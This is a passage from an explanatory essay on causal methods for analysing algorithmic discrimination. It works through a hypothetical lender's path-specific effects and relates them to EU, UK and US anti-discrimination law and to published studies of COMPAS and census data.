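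Income can also reflect earlier discrimination. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, a prejudiced employer turns down a qualified applicant, who then has less money and is more likely to default on a loan. The default itself is partly a result of discrimination. A lender that relies on income passes the employer's discrimination on to the borrower, but one that ignores income may give her a loan she can't repay. Calling income a resolving variable is therefore partly a decision about who should bear the consequences of someone else's discrimination.

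The length of a career gap can reflect several causes, including childcare. If the graph already includes years of experience, the path sex → childcare → career gap → hiring contains only the extra penalty for having been away. Two applicants with ten years of experience each would get different scores because one of them took a break. An employer therefore couldn't defend this path by saying that experience matters.

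Employers can treat absences differently according to their cause. A case study also titled *Counterfactual fairness* examines a court case about a food-delivery platform that ranked its riders. If a rider had an accident at work or the platform malfunctioned, the company used a simulation to avoid deducting points. It did not do this for some other causes of absence, and the court concluded that the company had designed the system this way deliberately, not because of a technical limitation.

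### Proxies in European and UK law

For a European employer, the case can depend on whether a path counts as direct or indirect discrimination. An employer can try to justify indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination is almost always unlawful, whatever the reason for it. Most legal scholars have treated biased software as indirect discrimination, but Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some widely used kinds of algorithm may discriminate directly.

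Their later paper with Hilde Weerts, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explains when a proxy has this effect. EU law doesn't require intent. The feature must have what courts call an "inextricable link" to the protected characteristic, and the program must use it in a way that leaves the person worse off. Pregnancy has such a link to sex, and marriage has one to sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples can't marry. An employer that marks down a career gap because the applicant was pregnant is therefore at much greater legal risk than one that marks down every gap.

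UK courts look for an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Among people aged 60 to 64, only men had to pay, so the rule discriminated directly. The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict. It found that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination, even though the ban might also affect people making a political statement.

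District would normally fail the UK test because members of both groups live in most districts, so the path through it would count as indirect discrimination even if everyone agreed to call district a proxy. The legal class of inextricably linked proxies is much narrower than the class Kilbertus and colleagues let analysts define.

A proxy that meets the legal test can still be easy to miss. Weerts and colleagues examined US census records that list each person's relationship to the householder. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between this variable and sex was only 0.271, because some categories, such as "not in family", contain similar numbers of women and men. Yet of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands, all but one were men. Features can also combine into a proxy. For example, the school a person attended may not indicate their sex unless the dates show that they attended before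 it admitted girls.

The law also excludes some paths that a causal analyst would include. In one UK case that Weerts and colleagues describe, an employer dismissed a woman after her romantic relationship with her manager ended. She argued that this would not have happened if she had been a man. The tribunal held that the break-up was the reason for the dismissal and her sex was only part of the background. A graph with the path sex → relationship → dismissal would be accurate, and the decision would be unfair under counterfactual fairness.

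The law may sometimes forbid the change that would make a decision fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so they pay too much. In a simple linear model, this unfairness arises because the formula leaves race out, and the insurer can correct it by including race. But the Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* that insurers may not use sex to set premiums, even though it helps to predict claims, and a formula that included race would probably be unlawful too.

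### When a good reason is enough

An employer accused of indirect discrimination in the EU has to show that its program serves a legitimate aim, that the program is a suitable way to achieve it, and that a less discriminatory way would not achieve it. The harm to workers must also be proportionate. This test is more demanding than labelling a variable as resolving, which doesn't require anyone to look for alternatives. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, infers that an employer should switch to a less biased program if one that is equally accurate is reasonably available.

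The legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects accurate programs to pass this test easily, since human judgment will rarely predict as well. Kelly-Lyth replies with the example of a program trained on a company's past successes, which learns that successful employees speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. The program predicts promotions well, but the managers who decide on them may favour men. Kelly-Lyth argues that courts could require the employer to explain why each feature is relevant to the job. This is a better test than accuracy, for the same reason that accurate predictions of future arrests don't justify counting past arrests.

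US law is less favourable to claimants. Weerts and colleagues note that disparate treatment requires intent or an explicit classification by the protected characteristic. If a program learns by itself to use district, the question is therefore usually one of disparate impact, and the company can defend itself by showing business necessity. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact rules, and several have since stopped enforcing them.

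*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) lists the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau among these agencies, and it is the most important of them for lenders. The bureau has also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued over the changes on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

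An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the Civil Rights Act still provides for disparate-impact claims in employment, and workers can bring them without the government's help. But a federal regulator examining the imaginary lender today would probably ask about the path group → approval, and about the use of district only if the lender seemed to have chosen it to exclude people.

### Who should decide, and what to record

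Binkyte and colleagues suggest that experts in the relevant field should sort the mediators into legitimate ones and proxies. Experts on credit can say how well income predicts repayment, but they have no special authority on whether a low income should count against borrowers when it results from past discrimination by employers. The lender has even less authority, since every path it treats as legitimate makes its program look fairer.

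A better division of labour is for the lender to propose labels and supply the evidence, for people from the affected groups to comment, and for a regulator or court to decide within limits that the legislature has set. Kelly-Lyth recommends algorithmic impact assessments, which would give outsiders a way to see how such a system works, and the labels could go there. For an unsecured loan, the record might look like this:

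| Path | Verdict | Reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| group → approval | Unacceptable | Group is not a measure of ability to repay | Nothing |
| group → district → approval | Unacceptable | The house is not security for the loan | Proof that district predicts repayment and that no less harmful feature would do |
| group → income → approval | Acceptable | Borrowers need income to make the payments | A measure of ability to repay that carries less past discrimination |

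The record should also list the people who decided, the date, the decision it covers and any objections. They should complete it before anyone calculates how much of the gap each path accounts for. Otherwise the lender will be tempted to find excuses for whichever path accounts for the most.

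## Computing the effect along each path

Once people have decided which of the lender's paths are acceptable, an analyst can calculate how much of the gap comes from each one. To do this, the analyst needs to know where members of each group live, what they earn, and how the program responds to every combination of district and income.

### The lender in numbers

Let A = 1 for members of the protected group and A = 0 for everyone else, the comparison group. The lender scores every district, and D = 1 means that the applicant lives in a low-scoring district. H = 1 means that the applicant has a high income. Within each group, district and income are independent.

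| | Comparison group (A = 0) | Protected group (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a low-score district | 20% | 60% |
| Has a high income | 70% | 50% |

The program gives each applicant an approval probability of

0.3 + 0.4H − 0.15D − 0.05A.

It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and approves the application if the number is below that probability. No real lender would do this, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The approval rate is 0.3 + 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.55, or 55 percent, for the comparison group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.36, or 36 percent, for the protected group.

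The literature's name for this disparity is the *total variation*. With Y = 1 for approval, it is

TV = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = −0.19,

where the minus sign means that the protected group does worse. The *total effect* compares the same rates when someone sets the group instead of observing it:

TE = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)).

The lender's graph has no confounders, so the total effect is also −0.19 and the whole 19-point gap is causal.

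### Nested counterfactuals

Judea Pearl's definition of a direct effect starts from a US employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The court held that the central question was whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Pearl (2001) shows in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that "everything else the same" can mean two things. An analyst can fix the mediators at one chosen value for everybody, which gives a *controlled direct effect*, or leave each person's mediators at the values they would have had without the change of race, which gives the *natural direct effect*.

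The natural and controlled direct effects can differ a great deal. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when the drug gives him headaches. Without the drug he takes no aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor made him take aspirin whether or not he took the drug, the drug would work, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

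Indirect effects have no controlled version. An analyst can block the paths through district and income by holding both fixed, but can't block the direct arrow from group to approval this way because no variable lies on it. Pearl solved this by letting the group take different values on different arrows.

The *natural direct effect* is the change in the comparison group's approval rate when the program reads "protected group" in the group field but the applicants' districts and incomes stay the same. The *natural indirect effect* is the change when the group field stays the same but the applicants have the districts and incomes they would have had as members of the protected group.

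The indirect effect contains one hypothetical inside another: what the program would decide if it read the income that an applicant would have had. This is a *nested counterfactual*. In symbols, D(a) and H(a) are the district and income that a person would have as a member of group a, and Y(a, d, h) is the program's decision when it reads group a, district d and income h. Then

NDE = P(Y(1, D(0), H(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0, D(0), H(0)) = 1)

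NIE = P(Y(0, D(1), H(1)) = 1) − P(Y(0, D(0), H(0)) = 1).

Nobody has ever seen an applicant who belongs to one group in the group field and to the other in the rest of her life. But if the graph is right and leaves out no hidden common causes, the program's treatment of real applicants supplies the missing numbers. Pearl's formulas, written for the lender, are

NDE = Σ [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, d, h) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, d, h)] × P(d, h | A = 0)

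NIE = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 0, d, h) × [P(d, h | A = 1) − P(d, h | A = 0)],

where Σ means adding up over the four combinations of district and income:

| District score and income | Approved if A = 0 | Approved if A = 1 | Share of comparison group | Share of protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, low income | 15% | 10% | 6% | 30% |
| Low score, high income | 55% | 50% | 14% | 30% |
| High score, low income | 30% | 25% | 24% | 20% |
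| High score, high income | 70% | 65% | 56% | 20% |

The approval rates differ by 5 points in every row, so the direct effect is a loss of 5 points. To find the indirect effect, the analyst applies the approval rates for A = 0 to the protected group's shares. That gives 41 percent instead of 55, a loss of 14 points. Freedman and colleagues similarly recalculated Berkeley's admission rates as if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions.

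Pearl notes that if the law stopped employers from learning an applicant's sex, any remaining preference would be the indirect effect. Similarly, if the lender entered A = 0 for everyone and changed nothing else, the gap would shrink from 19 points to 14. Retraining the program without A could produce a different gap, because the program might then rely more on proxies.

### Separating district from income

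Those 14 points combine a path that the regulator accepts with one that it rejects. To separate them, the analyst needs path-specific effects, which Pearl defined in the same paper. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, describe the idea as turning some arrows off. An arrow that is off keeps working, but it passes on the value that its starting variable would have had without the change. For the path through district, this means

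P(Y(0, D(1), H(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0, D(0), H(0)) = 1).

Only the district responds to the change of group. Zhang and colleagues give a recipe for computing such effects from data. The comparison group's approval rate is the sum, over all districts and incomes, of

P(Y = 1 | A = 0, d, h) × P(d | A = 0) × P(h | A = 0).

Each of these factors corresponds to one arrow leaving A. The analyst changes A = 0 to A = 1 in the factor for the chosen path, recomputes the sum and subtracts the original rate. Changing the district factor alone lowers the approval rate from 55 percent to 49 percent. Changing the income factor alone lowers it to 47 percent, and changing the approval factor alone lowers it to 50 percent. This method works for this graph but can fail if a chosen path shares its first arrow with a path that was not chosen.

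| Path | Points of the gap |
|---|---|
| group → approval | 5 |
| group → district → approval | 6 |
| group → income → approval | 8 |
| Total | 19 |

Because this program adds up its inputs, we can take a shortcut and multiply the effects along the path. Belonging to the protected group raises the probability of living in a low-score district by 0.4, and living there lowers the approval probability by 0.15. Multiplying the two gives 0.06, so this path lowers the approval probability by 6 percentage points. The geneticist Sewall Wright multiplied effects along paths this way in the 1920s.

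A version of the shortcut helps with attributes that have many values, such as age. Comparing every pair among 50 ages would take 1,225 comparisons. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the rates of change along the path, which are how fast the mediator changes with age and how fast the prediction changes with the mediator.

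### When the paths interact

The effects add up to the gap only because the program treats district and income separately. Suppose the lender revises the rule so that a low-score district counts only against people with low incomes, and counts twice as much:

0.3 + 0.4H − 0.3D(1 − H) − 0.05A.

The approval rates are now 56.2 percent and 36 percent, so the gap is 20.2 points. Changing one path at a time, starting from the comparison group, gives 5.0 points for the direct path, 3.6 for district and 9.2 for income. These add up to 17.8 points, leaving 2.4 that can't be attributed to any single path.

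The missing points come from people who have both a low income and a low-score district. If the comparison group moved to the protected group's districts but kept its own incomes, the share living in low-score districts would rise by 40 percentage points. Because 30 percent of the group has a low income, the loss would be 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 3.6 points. If the group's incomes had changed first, half would have low incomes, and the loss from the same move would be 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6.0 points. The 2.4-point difference is the *interaction*, the part of the loss that occurs only when both features change. The data can't show how much of it is due to district, just as measuring a field can't show how much of its area is due to its width.

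| Path | Changed before the others | Changed after the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Through district | 3.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Through income | 9.2 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Sum | 17.8 | 22.6 | 20.2 |

Neither of the first two columns adds up to the gap, but every number in them is meaningful. For example, the comparison group would lose 3.6 points if it had the protected group's districts, and the protected group would gain 6.0 points if it had the comparison group's districts and kept its own incomes.

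The choice between these numbers could decide a case. Zhang and colleagues report discrimination when an effect exceeds a threshold, such as 5 percentage points, a figure they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. The effect through district would be under that threshold at 3.6 points but over it at 6.0. Their formula starts from the disadvantaged group, so it would give 6.0. Starting from that group seems better for a complaint, because the result measures how much the district penalty harms the people complaining.

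The direct effect can depend on the order too. Suppose the program took its 5 points only from protected applicants in low-score districts. The direct effect would be 1 point if applicants had the comparison group's districts, and 3 points if they had the protected group's. Pearl's general formula deals with this by reversing one of the effects:

TE(0 → 1) = NDE(0 → 1) − NIE(1 → 0).

The subtraction means only that the mediators change after the group field has already changed. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, notes that people often criticise the formula for these opposite directions, and attributes them to interaction. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, show that choosing a version assigns the interaction to either the direct or the indirect effect, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary" in many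 contexts.

If one of two mediators influences the other, there are four paths, and each path's effect has eight versions. Daniel and colleagues count 4,096 ways to pick one version for each path. The four effects add up to the total effect in only 24 of these, one for each order in which an analyst could change the four paths.

Berarducci and colleagues prove that order doesn't matter when splitting an indirect effect among mediators if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of each other once the sensitive attribute and confounders are known. In the lender example, district and income are independent in this sense, but the revised rule is not linear.

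### Averaging over the orders

An analyst can avoid choosing an order by using them all. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) does this with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The analyst changes the paths in every possible order, records how much each path adds in each order, and takes the average. The lender's three paths can be changed in six orders. District comes before income in three of them and after it in the other three, so its share is the average of 3.6 and 6.0, or 4.8 points. Income's share is 10.4 points and the direct path's is 5.0, so the three shares add up to exactly 20.2.

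To test how much this matters, Pan and colleagues trained two kinds of model on US census records to predict income and on COMPAS records to predict reoffending. When they changed one path at a time, the sum of the effects differed from the gap by 23 to 29 percent of its size on the census data and by 59 to 66 percent on COMPAS. With averaging, the error was 7 to 10 percent on the census data and 6 to 15 percent on COMPAS. In theory it should have been zero, and the remaining error probably arose because they had to estimate how the features influence one another.

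Averages that add up are convenient, but the 4.8 points come from splitting the interaction equally, not from any change someone could make. Plečko prefers to report the interaction as a separate term, which would give 5.0, 3.6, 9.2 and 2.4 for the revised rule. He also proposes testing statistically whether the interaction differs from zero. If the test finds no difference, the analyst can use a simpler breakdown.

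A separate line is more informative here because it shows that the lender is hardest on people who are disadvantaged twice. Its drawback is that a test can easily miss a real interaction in a small sample.

If the lender abolished the district penalty, the approval rates would become 58 percent and 45 percent, and the gap would fall by 7.2 points, from 20.2 to 13.0. This is more than the path through district accounts for in any order. In low-score districts, where a fifth of the comparison group live, the penalty also makes a low income reduce the chance of approval by more, and the calculation counted the resulting 1.2 points as part of the income path. A lender that wants to know the result of a new rule should calculate the approval rates under that rule rather than rely on the path effects.

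### Adding the spurious part

Confounders are another source of disparity. Suppose the original program, with its separate penalties, also adds 10 points for applicants over 40. Because of recent migration, 40 percent of the protected group and 60 percent of the comparison group are over 40, and age is unrelated to district and income. The approval rates are now 40 and 61 percent, a gap of 21 percentage points. Part of this gap is spurious because age is a confounder.

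Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, split such a gap into counterfactual spurious, indirect and direct effects. Their *causal explanation formula* is easiest to follow as a series of steps from one group's approval rate to the other's:

| Applicants | Approval rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group as it is | 61% | |
| Protected group, if it had the comparison group's districts, incomes and group field | 59% | 2 points, spurious |
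| Protected group with its own districts and incomes, but the comparison group's field | 45% | 14 points, indirect |
| Protected group as it is | 40% | 5 points, direct |

In the first step, the people change but everything that their group influences stays the same, so only age can cause the difference. Writing m for the mediators and z for the confounders, and adding up over all their values, the three effects are

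spurious = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 0, m, z) × P(m | A = 0, z) × [P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)]

indirect = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 0, m, z) × [P(m | A = 1, z) − P(m | A = 0, z)] × P(z | A = 1)

direct = Σ [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m, z) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, m, z)] × P(m | A = 1, z) × P(z | A = 1).

Each line changes one factor and keeps the earlier changes, so the three lines add up to the total variation whatever the program's rule. (Zhang and Bareinboim define the direct effect in the opposite direction and subtract it, which gives the same number.) The order of the changes can still matter. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a second version of the formula that begins with the direct effect, and the two versions can divide the same gap differently if the paths interact.

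The spurious part matters because the total, direct and indirect effects all omit it. Zhang and Bareinboim give the example of a company where the hiring gap between religious groups comes entirely from a confounder, education, much as wealth produced the gap between conservatives and liberals in the imaginary hiring program. They still treat this spurious route as a possible form of discrimination, alongside the direct and indirect ones.

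The effects along individual paths can also be large when there is almost no observed gap. In one of their simulations, changing the sensitive attribute along the direct path alone lowered the probability of a favourable decision by about 81 percentage points, and changing it along the indirect path alone lowered it by about 80. Changing it along both paths made almost no difference, and the observed gap was less than one percentage point.

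### From a group to one applicant

All of these effects are averages over many people. Plečko writes the total effect as

TE = Σ [Y₁(u) − Y₀(u)] × P(u),

where u stands for a particular person with all their background factors, and Y₁(u) and Y₀(u) are the decisions that person would receive as a member of each group. Replacing P(u) with P(u | A = 1) gives the average for the protected group. Adding more facts about the applicant narrows the average further.

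In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) build a general definition on this idea, the *path-specific counterfactual effect*. An analyst chooses the paths along which to change the group and which known facts about the people concerned to take into account. With no facts, the result is the ordinary path-specific effect. If the analyst includes every path and all of an applicant's recorded features, it is the quantity that counterfactual fairness requires to be zero.

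An individual effect is easy to calculate when every relationship is linear. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that the applicant's counterfactual outcome is then her actual outcome plus the path-specific effect, which is the same for everyone. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* uses this to correct a prediction while keeping what is particular to the applicant. The method shifts her features by the average difference between the groups, as the income adjustment for counterfactual fairness does, but only along the unfair paths. If she lived in a better district than most of her group, she would keep that advantage, which she would have lost under an earlier method that averaged over the affected features.

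The imaginary lender's districts either have a low score or don't, so nobody can move by the average amount. Suppose a rejected applicant from the protected group has a low income and lives in a low-score district. Under the original rule, without the bonus for age, her approval probability was 10 percent, so the program must have drawn a random number above 0.10 to reject her. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) poses the equivalent question of whether a rejected college applicant would have been admitted if she had been male along the direct path only. For the loan, changing the group field raises the approval probability to 15 percent. With the same random number, the program would have approved her only if that number was between 0.10 and 0.15. Given her rejection, the chance of this is 0.05/0.90, or about 6 percent.

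The effect along the path through district is harder to compute because it depends on where she would have lived as a member of the comparison group. Sixty percent of her own group live in low-score districts, against 20 percent of the comparison group. If everyone who would live in such a district as a member of the comparison group would also do so as a member of the protected group, then a third of the people in her position would have lived in one anyway, and the other two-thirds would have lived in a higher-score district. But the figures are also compatible with all of them having lived in a higher-score district, if some members of her group who now live in higher-score districts would have lived in low-score ones.

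In a high-score district her approval probability would have been 25 percent, and the program would have approved her if its number was between 0.10 and 0.25. So the chance that she was denied the loan because of her district is between 11 and 17 percent. Both assumptions about where people would have lived give the same 6-point effect for her group. In such cases, Wu and colleagues search all the models that fit the data and report the lowest and highest answers. Collecting more records of this kind would not narrow the range, because nobody can observe where the same person would live as a member of each group.

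## Testing whether the result holds

The effect of district can be uncertain for a whole group as well as for one applicant. The lender's graph avoided this problem by leaving out any arrow between district and income, but in a real city, the district people live in affects which jobs they can reach.

### When one feature lies on two kinds of path

Adding an arrow from district to income gives the lender's graph four paths:

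- group → approval
- group → district → approval
- group → district → income → approval
- group → income → approval

Suppose the regulator accepts both paths that reach approval through income and objects to the other two. District now lies on both an objectionable path and an accepted one.

To measure the path group → district → approval by itself, the analyst has to imagine a comparison-group applicant with two districts at once. The program reads the district she would have had as a member of the protected group, but her income is what she would earn given the district she actually has. In symbols, the approval rate is

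P(Y(0, D(1), H(0, D(0))) = 1),

where H(a, d) is the income a person would have in group a and district d. The lender's records show where the members of each group live. They never show D(0) and D(1) for the same person.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called a feature in this position a *recanting witness*. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the calculation must treat the feature one way on one path and a contradictory way on another, so the feature resembles a witness who takes back her testimony. In a graph without hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable (computable from observed data if the graph is right) only if there is no recanting witness.

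Some numbers show how much is lost. As before, 20 percent of the comparison group and 60 percent of the protected group live in low-score districts, and 70 and 50 percent have high incomes. But now living in a low-score district lowers the chance of a high income by 25 percentage points:

| Share with a high income | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| In high-score districts | 75% | 65% |
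| In low-score districts | 50% | 40% |

Under the lender's revised rule, a low-score district counts only against people with low incomes. If the comparison group had the protected group's districts, it would lose a total of 10 points through the two paths that include district. The data determine this total but not how much of it runs through each path. The objectionable path's share depends on how many people would live in a low-score district whichever group they belonged to. It is 1.5 points if nobody would and 3.0 points if as many people as possible would. The other 7.0 to 8.5 points run through income, which the regulator accepts.

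The result depends on the regulator's labels as much as on the arrows. Zhang and colleagues object to every path through a redlining attribute, so if district is labelled as one, they need only the 10-point total. If the arrow instead runs from income to district, income lies on both the paths they object to and the paths they allow, and they can't separate the two effects. They then delete the arrow from district to approval, which stops the lender from using district without measuring how much harm it did.

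### Assumptions that restore an answer

The best solution is to show that district and income do not interact in the program. The lender's original rule took 15 points from everyone in a low-score district, whatever their income. Under that rule, the path group → district → approval accounts for 6 points and the path that continues through income accounts for 4, no matter who would have lived where. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, derive the general result for models without this interaction. An analyst with access to the lender's code can check whether district and income interact, but for a loan officer's decision she would have to assume that they do not.

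She could instead assume that everyone who would live in a low-score district as a member of the comparison group would also do so as a member of the protected group. The answer under the revised rule is then 3.0 points. Le and colleagues show that assuming linear equations also makes an answer possible, but such equations require group membership to change everyone's district score by the same amount, at least among people with the same background. That is impossible here because a district's score is either low or high.

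A third option is to change the question. *Recanting-twin effects*, which the statistician Iván Díaz introduced in 2023, replace one of the applicant's two districts with a district drawn at random from those of the relevant group. Analysts can always compute these effects if the graph is right and has no hidden common causes. For the lender's revised rule, the effects are 3.6 points for the objectionable path and 5.8 for the path that continues through income, with 0.6 left over. But 3.6 is above the range of possible answers to the original question, 1.5 to 3.0, because the random draw breaks the link between living in a low-score district and having a low income, and the revised rule penalises that combination.

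Le and colleagues simulated 320 settings in which a path could help some people and harm others. The twin effect and the original effect had opposite signs in 5 to 43 percent of cases, and they ranked the paths differently in 15 to 56 percent. How often they disagreed depended strongly on the correlation between the values a feature like district would take for the same person in each group. Nobody can observe this correlation. If a path moves everyone in the same direction, the signs agree. I would not use twin effects to decide which path a regulator should examine first.

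The difficulty does not arise for one path, group → income → approval, because its effect requires only that each applicant keep her own district throughout. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out the conditions for computing such an effect. Under the revised rule, the effect along this path is 4.6 points.

### Hidden causes and missing people

These calculations also assume that the analyst has recorded every common cause. The lender's list of inputs rules out hidden causes of approval, but not of repayment. Family wealth, for example, may help a borrower afford to live in a better district and keep paying after she loses her job. An analyst who has no record of wealth will attribute some of its effect on repayment to district.

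She can still work out how wrong she might be. Suppose half of all borrowers live in low-score districts and 80 percent of those borrowers repay. If she assumes that no hidden cause is at work, she can conclude that 80 percent of all borrowers would repay if everyone lived in such districts. Without that assumption, the answer could be anything from 40 to 90 percent, because the data don't show how many of the other half would repay there. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) gives formulas for the cases in between. If a hidden cause may be at work among only 10 percent of borrowers, the range is 72 to 90 percent.

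Another approach is to add an artificial hidden cause to the model and make it stronger until the conclusion changes. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) tried this on simulated loan applicants. They measured the share of applicants whose decision would change if their sex changed along forbidden paths only. With direct discrimination built into the data, the share was 43 percent. At the strongest setting they tried, the lower end of the estimate was still about 21 percent, above their threshold of 5 percent. This is reassuring only if real hidden causes are no stronger than the artificial one, which statistics can't settle and someone who knows lending has to judge.

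An analyst can sometimes measure traces of a hidden cause. For example, a parent's occupation might reflect family wealth. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four ways to use such traces to compute a path's effect, even when the graph also contains a recanting witness. Each requires further assumptions about how the traces relate to the hidden cause.

The records may also leave out people. Under the lender's original rule and graph, income accounts for 8 points of a 19-point gap. If branch staff talk half of the low-income members of the protected group out of applying, two-thirds of the group's remaining applicants have high incomes. The gap in the lender's records then shrinks to about 12 points, and the part that runs through income shrinks to about 1 point. The lender looks fairer because its staff discouraged people from applying. Repayment data have a similar flaw, since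 a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

When an effect is not identifiable, an analyst can report every value that fits the data and the graph. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, did something close to this for COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. They learned a graph from the data, corrected it with background knowledge and allowed for hidden common causes. They then sampled thousands of models that fitted the records and reported the range containing 95 percent of the answers. The target was a risk score above 5 out of 10. In percentage points, the contributions to each gap were:

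| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants against all others | +25 | 0 | 0 | +23 to +28 |
| Over 30 against under 30 | −20 | −45 to −3 | −11 to −4 | −26 to +32 |
| Men against women | +6 | 0 | −2 to +17 | −13 to +15 |

For age, the ranges are wide but still show that being over 30 lowers the chance of a high score, both directly and through the defendant's record. For sex, the data are not enough to tell whether the indirect effect raises or lowers the score.

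The zeros are less informative than they look, because Rho and colleagues' graph had no path of arrows from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects had to be zero. They conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, though they also argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim instead drew prior offences as a mediator between race and the COMPAS classification. If heavier policing gives Black residents longer records, some of those 25 points belong to an indirect path. The ranges allow for hidden causes, but they can still be wrong if the graph is wrong.

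An average can also hide the number of people a path harms. If a path makes half of a group worse off and the other half better off by the same amount, its average effect is zero. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) calculate ranges for the share of people made worse off along each path. Their real example is the Moving to Opportunity experiment, which was not about discrimination. It offered randomly chosen low-income families vouchers to help them move to less poor neighbourhoods. The outcome was adults' psychological distress and the mediator was neighbourhood poverty.

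They estimate that the vouchers harmed between 32 and 46 percent of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to between 27 and 54 percent. For harm through neighbourhood poverty, the range was 4 to 94 percent, which is almost too wide to be informative. Even in a randomised experiment, researchers never observe the same person both with and without a voucher. The lender would face the same obstacle if a court asked how many applicants were refused a loan because of their district.

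The 32 percent calls for caution too, because Yan and colleagues count even a slight worsening as harm. They also assume that no unrecorded factor affects both neighbourhood poverty and distress, and randomising the vouchers does not guarantee this.

### One dataset, three explanations

Changing the graph can undermine the result more than any of this. The Adult dataset contains US census records that researchers often use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Berarducci and colleagues analysed it twice with FairMind, their software for the standard fairness model, using sex as the sensitive attribute and real income as the target.

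In the first analysis, education was the confounder and weekly working hours the mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and about 16 of those points were a direct effect of sex. In the second analysis, the confounders were relationship status and native country, and the mediators were hours and occupation. The gap was 17 points, and 97 percent of it was spurious. Relationship status accounted for almost all of that spurious part. Berarducci and colleagues took this to show "no substantial discrimination."

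Relationship status can't be a confounder of sex. Its values include "husband" and "wife", and a married person's sex largely determines which one the census records, so the arrow should run from sex to relationship status. FairMind draws it the other way, though it treats relationship status as a mediator in another example, where the sensitive attribute is race.

The arithmetic also fails, because some of the groups it needs are almost empty. To remove the influence of a confounder, the software compares men and women who have the same value of it. That requires the incomes of female husbands, but Weerts and colleagues found only one in US census records. When no real person has a given combination of features, FairMind adds one imaginary person for each possible outcome, so it reports a 50 percent chance of a high income. Much of the second analysis's result for female husbands and male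 wives must come from these imaginary people.

They probably also explain why the gap fell from 19 points to 17. The observed gap comes from the data, so it should not depend on the graph, but each added variable creates more empty combinations to fill.

Zhang and colleagues had reached a third answer in 2017. They treated marital status, which doesn't reveal a person's sex, as an unjustifiable mediator.

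| Analysis | Role of marriage or relationship | Direct effect of sex | Where most of the gap arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berarducci and colleagues, first | Left out | about 16 points | Direct path |
| Berarducci and colleagues, second | Confounder | −0.5 points | 16.8 points spurious |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mediator | 2.5 points | 17.5 points through marital status |

The researchers prepared the data differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a reader would find direct discrimination in the first row, no discrimination in the second and indirect discrimination in the third. We can rule out the second. The choice between the other two depends on whether marriage belongs in the graph. I think it does, because marriage plausibly affects how much men and women work and earn.

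### Graphs learned from data

*Causal discovery* algorithms try to infer the graph from patterns of association in the data. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link when the two variables are unrelated among people who are alike in other respects. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. FCI works like PC but allows for hidden common causes, and it leaves the direction of an arrow open when the data don't determine it.

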